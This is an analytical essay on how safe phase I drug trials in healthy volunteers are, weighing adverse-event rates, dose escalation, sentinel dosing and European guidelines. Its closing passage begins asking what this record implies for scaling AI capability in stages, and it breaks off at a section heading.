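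The duty makes it hard to hide a dangerous drug from regulators without breaking the law. It does much less to inform the public, because regulators do not routinely publish what they learn. The Royal Statistical Society had to appeal to get even a sample of the British regulator's data. David Dodd, who runs the vaccine company GeoVax, told BioSpace that deaths in trials usually become public only if the trial is suspended or put on hold.

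The same article describes a near-death that seems to have attracted no publicity at the time. Anthony Japour, now head of iTolerance, recalled a healthy volunteer who "almost died" in a trial that combined two products, one of them already widely used. The investigators ended the study immediately, the volunteer was hospitalized and survived, and the parties settled a lawsuit out of court. Japour did not name the drug or say when or where the trial took place.

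That case would count as a disaster, because the volunteer's life was in danger, but it doesn't appear on the usual lists. We can't tell from one anecdote how many others are missing. The estimate of 1 disaster in 900 first-in-human trials in the EU is somewhat less vulnerable to such omissions, because it relies on incidents known to the European Medicines Agency rather than on journal articles. It would still be too low if companies or national regulators had failed to report some incidents to the agency.

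Sponsors also have a reason to look for harm. A volunteer who had joined 20 trials told Fisher and colleagues that companies have millions of dollars at stake and won't be able to sell a drug that makes people ill. The argument is reasonable, since it is much cheaper to drop a toxic drug after testing 30 people than after 3,000. But it gives companies a reason to find harm, but not to publish it. The incentive is also weaker for a small company with only one promising drug, since a company sometimes fails when its drug does, as a communications adviser told BioSpace.

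The most useful SAE rates do not depend on publication, which is the best reply to the worry about missing results. Pfizer's data included trials of drugs it had abandoned, and the Leeds figures came from the unit's own clinical reports. However, a company with an alarming record would be less willing to let outsiders study its files, and whether other companies' unpublished trials are much more dangerous remains an open question.

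### How much worse would unpublished trials have to be?

Let *u* be the share of trials that are unpublished, and suppose that their SAE rate is *k* times the rate in published trials. If published and unpublished trials are the same size on average, the overall rate is

published rate × [(1 − *u*) + *u* × *k*].

The overall rate is double the published one when the part in square brackets equals 2, which gives *k* = 1 + 1/*u*. The table applies this to the Dutch and French figures, assuming published trials have 3 SAEs per 1,000 participations.

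| Share of trials unpublished | Where the share comes from | How many times higher the unpublished rate must be | Unpublished rate needed, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | Dutch phase I trials outside cancer, reviewed in 2007 | 2.4 | 7.2 |
| 83% | Completed French phase I trials, approved in 1994 | 2.2 | 6.6 |

Because so many trials are unpublished, they would not need a much higher rate of harm than the published ones to make the overall rate twice the published rate. If only 10% of trials were unpublished, their rate would have to be 11 times the published rate.

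Pfizer's recorded SAEs are nevertheless too few for its unpublished trials to have had a rate of around 7 per 1,000. If 72% of its trials were unpublished and all 34 SAEs happened in them, their rate would be 4.3 per 1,000. With 83% unpublished, it would be 3.7. The same extreme assumption gives 6.5 and 5.7 per 1,000 for the Leeds trials, though these figures rest on only 15 events. To reach a rate of around 7 per 1,000, unpublished trials elsewhere would have to be more dangerous than those at either company, even if every SAE the two companies recorded happened in an unpublished trial. That is possible at badly run units but unlikely across the industry as a whole.

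This calculation offers little reassurance about disasters, because they are so rare that one or two missing cases could change the rate substantially.

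## Are most of the compounds simply mild at the doses given?

Most of the compounds do seem to be mild at the doses given. When Bayer first gave repeated doses of 12 new drugs to healthy men, those on the drugs had more adverse events than those on placebo, but hardly any more that were worse than mild. However, companies choose the compounds and doses with safety in mind. Animal tests remove some dangerous compounds before any volunteer takes them, and researchers often stop raising the dose before reaching a harmful one. Much less is known about what the same compounds would do at higher doses.

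An estimated 90% of healthy-volunteer trials are not first-in-human, and the drugs in them are almost by definition mild at the doses given, because people have usually taken them before and tolerated them. First-in-human trials are a better test of whether mild drugs explain the safety record.

### Bayer's repeated-dose trials

Jung and colleagues pooled 12 trials in which people took repeated doses of a new drug for the first time. All 12 drugs were small molecules. Seven were for heart and circulatory disease, three for lung disease, and one each for kidney and blood disease. The 496 men were 34 years old on average and took a drug or placebo for 5 to 21 days. Most trials had three or four dose steps, and the highest daily dose was 3 to 10 times the lowest.

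| Group | Men | Had any adverse event | Worst event was moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 126 | 49.2% | 4.0% |
| All on a drug | 370 | 62.4% | 4.9% |
| First dose step | 101 | 53.5% | 5.9% |
| Second | 101 | 64.4% | 2.0% |
| Third | 100 | 65.0% | 9.0% |
| Fourth | 59 | 74.6% | 1.7% |
| Fifth (one trial only) | 9 | 33.3% | 0% |

The gap of 13 percentage points between drug and placebo is unlikely to be due to chance (the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 23 points). Adverse events also became more common over the first four dose steps, so the drugs clearly had some effect. Most of them act on blood vessels, which explains why headache, flushing, blocked noses and red eyes were among the most frequent complaints. Part of the rise may be due to a change in the mix of drugs, though, because some trials had no fourth step. The first dose was given to 101 men and the fourth to 59.

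Moderate events did not follow the same pattern, affecting 8 of the 202 men in the first two steps (4.0%) and 10 of the 168 in the later steps (6.0%). These numbers are too small to rule out a modest rise, but most of the additional men with adverse events at higher doses had only mild ones.

Nobody on a drug had a severe adverse event. Three men had serious adverse events, and the investigators blamed the drugs for none of them. One man on a drug fainted, and staff learned only afterwards that he had a history of fainting. A man on placebo had a raised liver enzyme 37 days after his last dose, which the investigators put down to alcohol. Another man on placebo had minor surgery he had already planned.

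Blood tests also showed little difference between drug and placebo. The liver enzyme ALT rose to at least one and a half times the normal limit in 4.9% of men on a drug and 4.0% on placebo. Lipase, an enzyme from the pancreas, rose that much in 7.6% on a drug and 4.0% on placebo, a difference that could be due to chance.

Bayer did not stop any of the 12 trials early. The men tolerated even the top dose well in 11 trials, but in the other they tolerated it poorly because the drug widened their blood vessels too much. By the time of the analysis, Bayer had dropped six of the compounds, five of them in phase II. It dropped the sixth after its repeated-dose trial because the effect did not depend clearly enough on the dose.

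This is good evidence that these drugs were mild at these doses, but it has limits. The researchers all worked for Bayer, and most of the drugs were of one broad type, with side effects that staff could easily monitor. The drugs had also reached this stage only because earlier testing had not ruled them out.

### The first single doses

Adverse events were also mostly mild in the earlier trials, in which people took a single dose of a new drug. *How safe are our studies?* (Jung, Boettcher and Wensing, 2020) analysed 22 of Bayer's first-in-human trials from 2006 to 2016, which covered 10 of the 12 compounds above. The 1,250 people treated, 950 with a drug and 300 with placebo, had 952 adverse events, of which 88.2% were mild and four were severe. About 42% of those on a drug had at least one event, compared with 34% on placebo. Both figures are lower than in the repeated-dose trials, as one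 would expect with shorter treatment.

Five of the 1,250 people in Bayer's trials (4 per 1,000) had a serious adverse event that the investigators linked to the drug or to trial procedures. The equivalent rate in Pfizer's trials, many of which probably tested drugs that people had already taken, was 1.6 per 1,000. At Pfizer's rate, Bayer would have had about two such events, with around a 1 in 18 chance of five or more. This is weak evidence that first-in-human trials are more dangerous than the average healthy-volunteer trial, even though the typical adverse event is a mild headache.

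Jung and colleagues also found that people in these trials reported more adverse events than people in Bayer's trials from 2000 to 2005. The increase also occurred in the placebo groups, and placebo can't have become more harmful, so the most likely cause is more thorough recording.

### How high did the doses go?

In the repeated-dose trials, Bayer mostly started at the lower end of the dose range it expected patients to need and stopped at the upper end. In its current *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks*, the European Medicines Agency similarly advises sponsors to generally keep healthy volunteers within the range of doses at which the drug has its intended effect. Sponsors may go higher if they can justify it scientifically and the risk is acceptable.

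The agency also considers it "inappropriate" to design a healthy-volunteer trial around finding the maximum tolerated dose, the highest dose people can take without unacceptable side effects. A sponsor who follows this advice stops raising the dose once the drug has its intended effect, so no one learns from the trial how much more would have been harmful.

Single doses went much higher. *First in Human (FiH) studies in healthy volunteers* (Jung, Mueck and Wensing, 2019) reviewed dosing in 24 of Bayer's first-in-human trials from 2006 to 2016. Researchers started 20 of the 22 chemical drugs below the lowest dose they expected to work. They then raised the dose at most threefold per step at first and at most twofold per step later. On average, the highest dose they gave was 30 times the lowest dose they expected to work, although none of the trials was designed to find the maximum tolerated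 dose.

A 30-fold margin suggests that many of these compounds are mild in themselves, at least as a single dose. The exact figure deserves less weight because it comes from a conference abstract that was not peer-reviewed, and a few very large ratios could have raised the average. Patients may also need several times the lowest effective dose, which would shrink the margin.

Capped doses can't fully explain the good record of older trials either, because sponsors did not always cap them. The European advice dates from 2017, six years after the last of the Pfizer trials. A draft of it called the search for a maximum tolerated dose "unethical" in healthy volunteers. The British Pharmacological Society's *Response to EMA Guidelines investigational medicinal products* noted that this dose was often the main outcome of such trials. *Pharmacodynamic Effects of an Angiotensin II Receptor-Antagonist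 in Phase I* describes Bayer's first human trials of one blood-pressure drug, in which researchers raised the dose for as long as nobody had unacceptable side effects.

Drug companies have objected to capping the dose in every trial. EFPIA, their European trade body, argued that an unnecessary cap can hold back drug development and create a false sense of security. The London trial supports the second point, because the six men who fell ill had received the lowest dose, and a cap on the top dose would not have protected them.

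### How often does toxicity end a drug's development?

If most compounds are mild, companies should rarely have to abandon one in phase I because it harms people. They do abandon many at this stage. Karakunnel and colleagues report that about 70% of experimental drugs pass phase I in the United States. An industry survey cited in *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* found that only 44% of compounds get from the first human dose to the first dose in a patient. The two figures cover different parts of development, and neither shows how often companies abandoned a compound because it was toxic.

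Bayer's review of 24 trials does give reasons for stopping compounds. The company stopped seven during or after the first human trial, five because of how the body absorbed or processed the drug and two because they lowered blood pressure too much. Toxicity ended the development of 2 compounds in 24, or 8%. With numbers this small, the true share could be from 1% to 27%.

*Need for NAMs*, which draws on 17 publications about why drugs fail, expected safety to cause most phase I failures, since phase I mainly tests safety. Safety caused only two of Bayer's seven failures, but seven cases from one department can't settle the question.

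Reliable figures on why companies abandon drugs are scarce because companies often don't give their reasons. *Computational integration and meta-analysis of abandoned cardio-(vascular/renal/metabolic) therapeutics discontinued during clinical trials* describes a database of 92 heart, kidney and metabolic drugs that companies abandoned between 2011 and 2022. The researchers found no stated reason for 52 of them. A company may be more willing to announce a change of strategy than a toxic drug, so any count of stated reasons could make toxicity look rarer than it is.

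Many drugs that pass phase I later turn out to be too harmful. *Drug Development and the Use of Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Cardiomyocytes* cites an analysis of 218 drug projects that failed between phase II and the application for approval in 2013–2015. Of the 174 with a stated reason, 24%, or about 42, failed for safety reasons, which included having a harmful dose too close to the useful one. Most of these drugs had presumably passed through phase I without raising serious safety concerns. Later trials can reveal harms that a short trial in a few dozen healthy people would miss, because they involve more patients, who are less healthy and usually take the drug for longer.

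### Trials that look for the toxic dose

Cancer researchers have traditionally raised the dose until it became toxic, on the theory that the highest dose a patient can tolerate will shrink the tumour most. The European guidance discourages this practice in healthy volunteers.

In the standard "3 + 3" design, three patients take the first dose. If none of them has a dose-limiting toxicity, meaning a side effect bad enough to count against raising the dose, three more patients take the next dose. If one does, up to three more take the same dose. The researchers stop raising the dose once two patients at the same level have such a reaction, so a trial that runs its full course harms at least two people by design. The researchers then test more patients at the level below.

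*Dose-Levels and First Signs of Efficacy in Contemporary Oncology Phase 1 Clinical Trials* (Ferte, Soria and Penel, 2011) reviewed 317 cancer trials and found that 65.9% had established a maximum tolerated dose. Only one of Bayer's 12 repeated-dose trials reached a dose that volunteers tolerated poorly. The number of dose levels does not explain the difference, because the cancer trials tested a median of five. *How First‐Time‐in‐Human Studies Are Being Performed* (Buoen, Bjerrum and Thomsen, 2005) surveyed 105 dose-escalation trials in 3,323 healthy volunteers and found an average of five.

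Whether researchers find a toxic dose when they look for one also depends on the type of drug. Trials of conventional chemotherapy, which kills dividing cells, established a maximum tolerated dose 75.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for targeted drugs, which act on particular molecules in the cancer. Some targeted drugs may be mild across a wide range of doses. An antibody, for example, may have no more effect once it has occupied all of its targets. But Ferte and colleagues suggest that some investigators and companies may also have stopped early to save time and money.

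### Deaths in children's cancer trials

*Risk and surrogate benefit for pediatric Phase I trials in oncology* (Waligora, Bala and colleagues, 2018) pooled 170 phase I cancer trials with 4,604 patients, most of them children, and estimated that the drugs killed 2.09% of patients, or about 1 in 48. Patients also had an average of 1.32 severe or life-threatening drug-related events each.

The death rate is uncertain because only 70 of the 170 trials reported on drug-related deaths. Those 70 trials reported 37 such deaths among 1,838 patients. If the other 100 trials had no drug-related deaths, the rate across all 4,604 patients would be 0.8%. Even that is about 30 times the highest death rate compatible with Pfizer's record of no deaths in 11,028 participations.

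Factors other than higher doses also contribute to the difference. Patients in phase I cancer trials generally have advanced disease and have run out of standard treatments, so they may die of a side effect that a healthy person would survive. It is also harder to tell whether the drug or the cancer killed them. Chemotherapy inherently damages healthy cells, and its useful dose is close to its harmful one. Also, 69 of the 170 trials combined two or more drugs.

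A comparison within the cancer trials removes some of these problems. Solid-tumour patients on chemotherapy alone had an average of 2.01 severe or life-threatening events, compared with 0.79 for those on targeted drugs alone. All of these patients had cancer, so the type of drug probably explains much of that difference. But even 0.79 is about 35 times the rate of severe events at Pfizer's units. Illness, dose and length of treatment must account for much of the remaining gap, and we can't separate their effects using these figures.

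Raising doses too quickly probably did not cause the deaths. In 144 of the 170 trials, the first increase less than doubled the dose, whereas Bayer sometimes tripled low doses in healthy volunteers. In at least 111, researchers had already tested the drug in adults before the trial began. Waligora and colleagues still found rates of serious harm similar to those in adult cancer trials.

### Do companies make the compounds mild?

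One objection to the mildness explanation is that it treats mildness as luck, when companies work hard to achieve it. Before a trial begins, chemists choose among many versions of a molecule, partly by studying how the body will absorb and break down each one. Toxicologists then give the chosen compound to animals to see which organs it damages and at what dose, and volunteers receive only compounds that pass this screening.

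The objection is largely right. According to the survey in *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies*, only 66% of compounds that enter formal toxicity testing reach a first human dose. Companies drop some of the other 34% because of poor absorption or cost, but even a few very dangerous compounds among them would matter a great deal.

The earlier estimate was that 1 in 900 first-in-human trials ends in disaster. If 1% of the compounds dropped before human testing would have caused a disaster, and companies had tested every compound on people, then for every 100 compounds tested, the dropped ones would have caused 0.34 disasters and the rest 0.07. Together, that is nearly four times the estimated rate. If the share were 10%, the rate would be about 31 times as high. The real share is unknown because those compounds are not given to people.

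Animal tests remove compounds that harm animals and people alike, so the dangerous compounds that reach volunteers will tend to be those that seemed safe in animals, as TGN1412 did. *Establishing risk of human experimentation with drugs*, a commentary on that trial, notes that unexpected reactions to earlier small-molecule drugs were mostly reversible. Biotechnology has since produced drugs so specific to human targets that animal tests may predict their effects less well.

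The Bayer evidence is weaker for biological drugs, where reassurance would be most useful. All 12 drugs in the repeated-dose trials were small molecules, as were 22 of the 24 in the dosing review. Barton and colleagues found a similar mix of mild, moderate and severe events on drug and placebo in Leeds, in trials that included biological drugs. However, their test could easily have missed a small excess of severe events.

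### A mild dose is not the same as a mild compound

Paracetamol is mild at the dose on the packet but can destroy the liver at a much higher one. *Non-clinical studies in the process of new drug development* lists it, under its American name acetaminophen, among drugs still on the market that can harm the liver at high doses. A trial that tested only the usual dose would have correctly shown that dose to be harmless, but would not have revealed the danger of higher doses.

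Two compounds can therefore have equally clean phase I records even if one becomes dangerous at twice the highest dose tested and the other only at a hundred times that dose. Researchers could tell them apart only by raising the dose further, which would put volunteers at risk for information that patients may never need. The difference hardly matters to a prospective volunteer as long as the dose stays low, but it matters a great deal for predicting the effects of higher doses.

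The length of treatment matters as well as the dose. *Non-clinical studies in the process of new drug development* also lists long exposure among the usual causes of the toxic effects that end a drug's development, and treatment in Bayer's trials never lasted more than 21 days. BIA 10-2474 had caused no concern as a single dose of 100 mg, but 50 mg a day for five or six days killed one man and injured four others.

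American regulators apply this distinction to targeted cancer drugs. Karakunnel and colleagues report that the FDA supports testing a cancer drug in healthy volunteers if it does not kill cells the way chemotherapy does, but only for one or two doses. Patients may take the same drug for months.

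## Does careful dose escalation prevent disasters?

No study has compared careful dose escalation with careless escalation, so the evidence that it prevents disasters is indirect. An ethics committee would never approve such a study. If disasters occur in about 1 in 900 first-in-human trials in healthy volunteers, the study would also need about 85,000 trials to detect a halving of the rate. At the rate the European Union ran such trials before 2016, that would take more than 500 years. The indirect evidence suggests that escalation stops some harmful drugs early and that dosing one person first can limit how many people a disaster injures. There is much less evidence that either practice makes disasters rarer.

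Specialists often credit the procedures for the good safety record. *Sentinel Dosing* (Bonate, Rogge and colleagues, 2025), a statement for the American College of Clinical Pharmacology, calls the very low number of major incidents "a testament to the overall safety" of the process. *Dose Escalation* (2018), a blog post from the MHRA, Britain's drug regulator, describes the record of first-in-human trials as excellent, with London and Rennes as the exceptions. But if most compounds are mild at the doses given, the record would look much the same even if escalation prevented no harm.

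Bayer's 12 repeated-dose trials allow a rough estimate of how much harm escalation prevented. Of the 370 men, 18 had moderate adverse events. If Bayer had skipped the first two dose steps, and these events had been as common in all the men as in the later steps, 22 would have had them. Escalation therefore prevented very little harm from those drugs, though Bayer could not have known that in advance.

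### Trials that stopped in time

Better evidence comes from trials that stopped after a warning sign but before anyone was badly hurt. Septerna (2025) announced in February that it was ending its phase I trial of SEP-786, a pill for people whose bodies make too little of the hormone that controls calcium. Healthy volunteers had taken single rising doses and then repeated ones. Two people in the repeated-dose part developed severe (grade 3) rises in unconjugated bilirubin, a waste product the liver normally processes. Both were in the highest-dose cohort, according to *Septerna pulls lead hypoparathyroidism drug on bilirubin levels* (Carey, 2025). Staff stopped giving them the drug, and the rises proved reversible. The trial had no serious adverse events or cases of liver injury.

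Animal studies lasting 28 days had not predicted the problem. Escalation revealed it in two people, at a dose where the effect was still reversible. If Septerna had gone straight from animals to a large trial at the top dose, the problem would probably have affected many more people.

It is less clear that Septerna averted a disaster. Raised unconjugated bilirubin can be harmless, and people with Gilbert's syndrome, a common inherited condition, have it all their lives. Neither volunteer had the rise in liver enzymes that usually accompanies liver damage. Septerna described the halt as its own decision after "careful evaluation", and did not mention a stopping rule. It had several chemically unrelated compounds ready to replace the drug. A company with only one drug might have carried on at a lower dose. The decision was still expensive for Septerna, whose shares opened 65% lower that day,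 according to Fierce Biotech's *Septerna drops lead asset over bilirubin side effects* (2025).

Fierce Biotech names three other companies, Third Harmonic, Centessa and Surrozen, whose trials had recently failed because of raised liver enzymes, though not all of those trials were in healthy volunteers. In all these cases, and for the two compounds Bayer dropped because they lowered blood pressure too much, the warning was something trial staff measure routinely. So these cases are weaker evidence that escalation would catch a rarer kind of harm, such as the brain damage in Rennes.

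There seems to be no published count of how often healthy-volunteer trials trigger their stopping rules. Bayer stopped none of its 12 repeated-dose trials early, but with so few trials, the true share stopped early could be as high as 22%. Even a larger count would be hard to interpret, because some halts are false alarms and investigators don't keep dosing volunteers to find out which.

Stopping rules also differ greatly in how easily they halt a trial. *Safety, tolerability, pharmacokinetics, and immunogenicity of an anti-SARS-CoV-2 monoclonal antibody HFB30132A* describes a rule that paused escalation if two or more volunteers had grade 3 events that the investigator or sponsor linked to the drug, apart from treatable infusion reactions. A committee would then find out who had received the drug and decide whether to continue. The two bilirubin rises in the SEP-786 trial would have met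 this rule if the investigator or sponsor had judged them drug-related. In the Rennes trial, half of a cohort had to have severe events before escalation stopped.

Suppose six people in a cohort take a drug, two take placebo, and each person on the drug has a 30% chance of a severe event. If nobody on placebo has one, the two-person rule has a 58% chance of stopping escalation. The Rennes rule, which requires severe events in four of the eight people, has a 7% chance. If each person on the drug instead has a 50% chance of a severe event, the rules' chances of stopping escalation rise to 89% and 34%.

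Neither rule covers the remaining doses for people already in the cohort, which was the other gap in the Rennes protocol. *Who is a ‘healthy subject’?*, a consensus paper on trial design, calls for separate stopping rules for the whole trial, each cohort and each volunteer.

### Did the European guidelines make trials safer?

Europe has tightened its guidance twice, each time after a disaster. A year after the London trial, the European Medicines Agency's *‘First-in-man’ clinical trials guideline released for public consultation* (2007) announced a draft guideline for potentially high-risk medicines. The final version was due to take effect on 1 September 2007 (MedNous, *New guideline on first-in-man studies to take effect in September*, 2007). According to Bonate and colleagues, it recommended dosing one volunteer in each cohort first, followed by an "adequate period of observation". The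 guideline did not define that period, which is typically at least a day.

The British inquiry into the London trial had also recommended starting at the lowest dose likely to have a measurable effect in people. That would have ruled out TeGenero's starting dose.

The 2007 guideline was in force when Biotrial ran the Rennes trial, but Bial had not considered its drug high-risk. The revised guideline, in force since February 2018, covers protocols that combine single doses, repeated doses and other parts, as the Rennes protocol did. The EMA tells sponsors to use data from one part of a trial to decide whether to begin the next and at what doses. *Designing integrated early-phase protocols to reduce substantial modifications* explains that sponsors must also define in advance the criteria for moving on and who will decide. The revised guideline also recommends two sentinels in trials with a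 placebo group, one on the drug and one on placebo.

Practice clearly did change for one risky class of drug. *Determination of starting dose of the T cell-redirecting bispecific antibody ERY974* reports that developers used the lowest-effect method to set the first human dose for 14 of 17 antibodies that direct T cells against cancer. Like TGN1412, these drugs activate T cells, but researchers test them in patients rather than healthy volunteers.

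Changes in healthy-volunteer trials after 2017 are harder to find. *The New First-in-Human EMA Guideline* (Breithaupt-Grögler, Hardman and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey sent to about 1,000 people in early drug development, of whom 125 replied. Of these, 74% saw at most minor changes in how they chose starting doses, and 68% saw little or no change in stopping rules. Yet more than 90% thought the revised guideline as a whole was a marked change from current practice. At a meeting in September 2018, an assessor from the British regulator said the revision had had no noticeable impact on applications or approvals.

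One possible reason is that good research units already did most of what the revision asked. But the French agency said it often saw poorly defined stopping rules, and the German agency said it regularly objected to missing sentinels. In polls at the meeting, 88% of respondents said that regulators applied the guidance inconsistently across Europe, and 89% said that companies shopped around for the least demanding agency.

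The delegates' views on repeated doses suggest that they had only partly learned the lesson of Rennes. They generally felt that a repeated-dose cohort did not need sentinels if other volunteers had already taken a single dose at least as large. By that reasoning, the last Rennes cohort would not have needed sentinels, because its daily dose was half the largest single dose.

Dutch researchers have since proposed a way to decide when sentinels are needed. *Sentinel dosing* (Heuberger, de Jongh and colleagues, 2025) notes that the European guidance does not specify which cohorts or dose levels should have them. It presents a decision tree based on the drug, the trial design and what researchers already know. Three Dutch units have used the tree since 2024.

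Even if every unit had followed the guidelines, disasters have been too rare to show whether the guidelines work. The EU had one known disaster among healthy volunteers between 2005 and the first guideline, one between the first guideline and the revision, and none since. If the revision had no effect, then at about 160 first-in-human trials a year in healthy volunteers and one disaster per 900 trials, we would expect about 1.5 disasters between February 2018 and October 2026, and the chance of having none would be about 22%. The EU would have to go without a disaster until about 2035 for that chance to fall below 5%.

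A comparison of disaster rates before and after each version of the guideline would also be biased in the guideline's favour. Regulators wrote each version in response to a recent disaster, and because disasters are rare, a period without one would probably have followed anyway. The drugs being tested also changed over the same years and included more antibodies.

### What difference does a sentinel make?

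Suppose six people are due to receive a drug that harms each of them with probability p, independently of the others. If all six take it at once, the expected number of casualties is 6p. If one person, the sentinel, takes it first, staff can wait and cancel the other five doses if the sentinel falls ill in that time. The expected number of casualties is then p for the sentinel plus (1 − p) × 5p for the others, who take the drug only if the sentinel stays well. Using a sentinel therefore prevents 5p² casualties on average.

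| Chance that the drug harms each person | Chance that it harms at least one of the six | Expected casualties without a sentinel | With a sentinel, if harm appears during the wait | With a sentinel, if harm appears after the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 50% | 98% | 3 | 1.75 | 3 |
| 10% | 47% | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.6 |

Sentinel dosing reduces the number of people hurt, but not the chance that at least one person in a cohort is hurt. Either the sentinel falls ill, or the sentinel stays well and the other five take the drug as planned.

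The London trial was close to the case in the top row of the table, since TGN1412 quickly affected all six men who received it. Bonate and colleagues agree that dosing a sentinel first would have spared the other five, but point out that the sentinel would still have suffered a life-threatening reaction. Sentinel dosing would therefore have made the disaster much smaller but would not have prevented it.

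A sentinel, a participant dosed before the rest of the group, helps much less if the drug harms only some people. If the drug harms 10% of people, a single sentinel given the drug will show no harm nine times out of ten. Bonate and colleagues warn that an uneventful sentinel dose can create a false sense of security.

Regulators at the 2018 meeting wanted sentinels to start at least 24 to 48 hours before the rest of the cohort, depending on how long the drug stays in the body. Even two days would have been too short in Rennes, where the harm appeared around the fifth day.

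Trials can wait longer before dosing the rest of a cohort. *Pharmacokinetics, safety, and tolerability of fosmanogepix IV to oral switch* describes an antifungal drug trial that began in 2018. In each of the first two cohorts, one volunteer on the drug and one on placebo completed all seven days of dosing before the other six started.

If Biotrial had used that design for its last cohort, it would probably have spared most of the men. A sentinel picked at random would have had a five in six chance of being one of the five men whom the drug killed or injured, and he would then have been the only casualty. If the sentinel had been the sixth man, the drug would have harmed all five of the others. On average, the design would have led to about 1.7 casualties instead of five, assuming that each man would have reacted in the same way within seven days.

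Using sentinels adds about a week per cohort. Bonate and colleagues object to requiring them for every new drug because of the delay and cost. They give the example of a drug that the body converts into an already approved medicine. Their objection is reasonable for such drugs, but much less so for a compound like BIA 10-2474, the Rennes drug, which has several of the features they list as reasons to use a sentinel.

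Unlike sentinel dosing, raising the dose between cohorts can prevent a disaster altogether if a lower dose causes a milder form of the same harm and researchers stop there. The drug then looks like any other abandoned compound, and nobody can tell how bad the next dose would have been. Lists of disasters include only the cases where escalation failed, so they can't show how often it succeeded. The London disaster happened at the first dose tested, and the lower doses in Rennes had given no clear warning.

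### Do the Leeds trials show that low doses protect volunteers?

*A Meta-Analysis of Adverse Events in the Phase I Clinical Trials* found that first-in-human trials at Fortrea's unit in Leeds had fewer adverse events than other trials. Low doses are one plausible reason. Wexler and Bertelsen (2011), in *A Brief Survey of First‐in‐Human Studies*, found that researchers set starting doses with large safety margins, often larger than regulators required, and that the most common dose increase was a doubling.

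The length of the trial could also explain much of the difference, because people who spend longer in a trial have more time to catch a cold or report a headache. In Bayer's trials, the share of volunteers with an adverse event was higher in the repeated-dose trials than in the shorter single-dose ones, by 15 percentage points among those on placebo and 20 among those on the drugs. This suggests that about three-quarters of the increase in the drug group was not caused by the drugs.

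If first-in-human trials at Leeds were shorter than the others, they would have had fewer adverse events even with the same doses. A fair test would compare single-dose trials of similar length and adjust for the dose, though it would still mostly measure minor complaints.

### When does escalation work?

Escalation can protect volunteers only if the harm grows gradually with the dose, appears quickly, shows up in something staff measure, and can be reversed or treated. The three best-described cases differ on all four conditions.

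| Condition | SEP-786 | TGN1412 | BIA 10-2474 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm grows gradually with dose | Probably, since both events came at the highest dose | Unknown, since the first dose was already close to a full one | Apparently not, since lower doses gave no clear warning |
| Harm appears quickly | Soon enough to stop before lasting injury | Within 95 minutes | On about the fifth day |
| Staff can measure it | Yes, with a routine blood test | Yes, but after all six men had received the drug | Poorly, with almost no formal neurological testing |
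| Harm can be reversed or treated | Yes | Partly, with intensive care | No, for most of those affected |

How much warning a lower dose gives depends on how steeply harm rises. Pharmacologists often describe this with the Hill equation, in which the share of people affected at dose D is

D^h / (D^h + M^h),

where M is the dose that affects half of them and h sets the steepness. Each doubling of the dose then multiplies the odds of harm by 2^h. Suppose a dose harms 10% of people. Doubling it harms 18% if h is 1, 64% if h is 4 and 97% if h is 8. At the 10% dose, a cohort of six has a 53% chance of no casualties, so an uneventful cohort can be followed by one in which almost everyone is hurt. Bonate and colleagues list a steep response to dose among their reasons for using sentinels.

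Harm can also appear late because the drug builds up. If the body takes five days to clear half of a drug, daily doses eventually raise its level to nearly eight times the level after a single dose. It takes about 17 days to reach 90% of that peak. Staff who watch a sentinel for one day see only the effect of the first dose.

A drug's harm may come from substances the body makes from it rather than from the drug itself. Hinder and Sinha (2025), in *Letter to the editor of the Brit J Clin Pharmacol*, warn that these substances may go undetected after a single dose but accumulate to toxic levels with repeated doses. They note that researchers have discussed this possibility for BIA 10-2474. Animal studies may also miss these substances if only humans produce them.

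Some harms take so long to appear that even a week of watching a sentinel participant would miss them. *Dose finding studies for therapies with late‐onset toxicities* describes a trial of a radioactive cancer drug in which researchers counted dose-limiting toxic effects only during the first six weeks, so an effect that took three months to appear would not have counted. Waiting three months at each dose level would catch such effects, but a trial with five levels would then last well over a year.

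Staff also need to measure the right thing before they give the next dose. Joop van Gerven, who chaired the Dutch committee on human research, told the 2018 meeting that sponsors were doing too little to study what a drug might act on besides its target. Other delegates said that laboratories often analysed markers of a drug's effect only after the trial had ended, too late to guide escalation.

If harm is irreversible, its first sign may already be a lasting injury. Unlike a course of pills, an infusion can't be stopped once it has been given. Bonate and colleagues therefore recommend sentinels for injected drugs whose toxic effects are hard to treat, and for drugs that bind permanently to their targets. Hinder and Sinha suggest that a drug that blocks a target may be easier to assess than one that activates it, because the maximum effect of blocking is more predictable. That fits TGN1412,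 which activated T cells. But the same reasoning would have given false reassurance about BIA 10-2474, which blocked its intended target but probably caused harm by acting on others.

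## What does this record license for scaling AI in stages?

The phase I record is weak evidence that scaling AI in stages will be safe. The argument for relying on it is that researchers raised doses in small steps, checked the results each time and rarely hurt anyone, so AI developers who raise capability in small steps can expect the same. That follows only if the small steps kept the volunteers safe, and if AI systems become dangerous in the way drugs do. The evidence that small steps prevent disasters is weak, and AI differs from drugs in several ways that make small steps less likely to work.

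### Who compares AI with drug testing?

At a US congressional hearing in 2023, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, asked for a system like the FDA's to weigh the risks and benefits of large-scale AI deployments. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares today's AI with drugs, cars and aeroplanes, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He would require outside testing and let the government block a release, and he takes the US aviation regulator as his model. He also thinks the most powerful systems may soon look more like nuclear materials.

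*Certified Safe* (2024) compares approval of AI to clinical trials, which can take a decade in total, and to aircraft certification, which takes thousands of hours of flying. It raises the question of how reliably anyone can build and run equivalent tests for AI. Clinical testing is also expensive, accounting for about 60% of the cost of developing a successful drug, according to an estimate in *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*.

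OpenAI has doubts about a similar comparison, between AI and the aviation and nuclear power industries. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, it said equally rigorous safety arguments would be hard to make for AI because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* argues that testing before release is necessary but not sufficient, since some dangers may appear only in use.

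Marcus and Amodei want an outside body that can refuse permission. Whether the low rate of harm in phase I trials predicts anything about AI is a separate question that depends on why the rate was low.

### How do developers stage their work now?

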